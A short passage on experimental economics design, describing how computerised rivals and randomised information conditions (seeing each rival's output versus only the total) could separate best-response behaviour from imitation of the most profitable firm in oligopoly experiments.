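In a group of human subjects, such situations may become rare as outputs converge. With computerised rivals, the experimenter could create them as often as needed, even in late rounds, and present the same ones to every subject. With enough repetitions per person, the experimenter could also tell whether a population contains two types of people, each with its own rule, or people who switch between rules.

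The experimenter could then randomly assign subjects to learn either each rival's output or only the total. Hiding only rivals' profits would not be enough, because all firms earn the same margin and anyone who sees the individual outputs and the price can work out who earned the most. Subjects who know only the total can still calculate a best response, but they can't copy the most profitable firm. If they choose 2.5 while subjects with full information choose 4, the difference must come from what they know about individual rivals.
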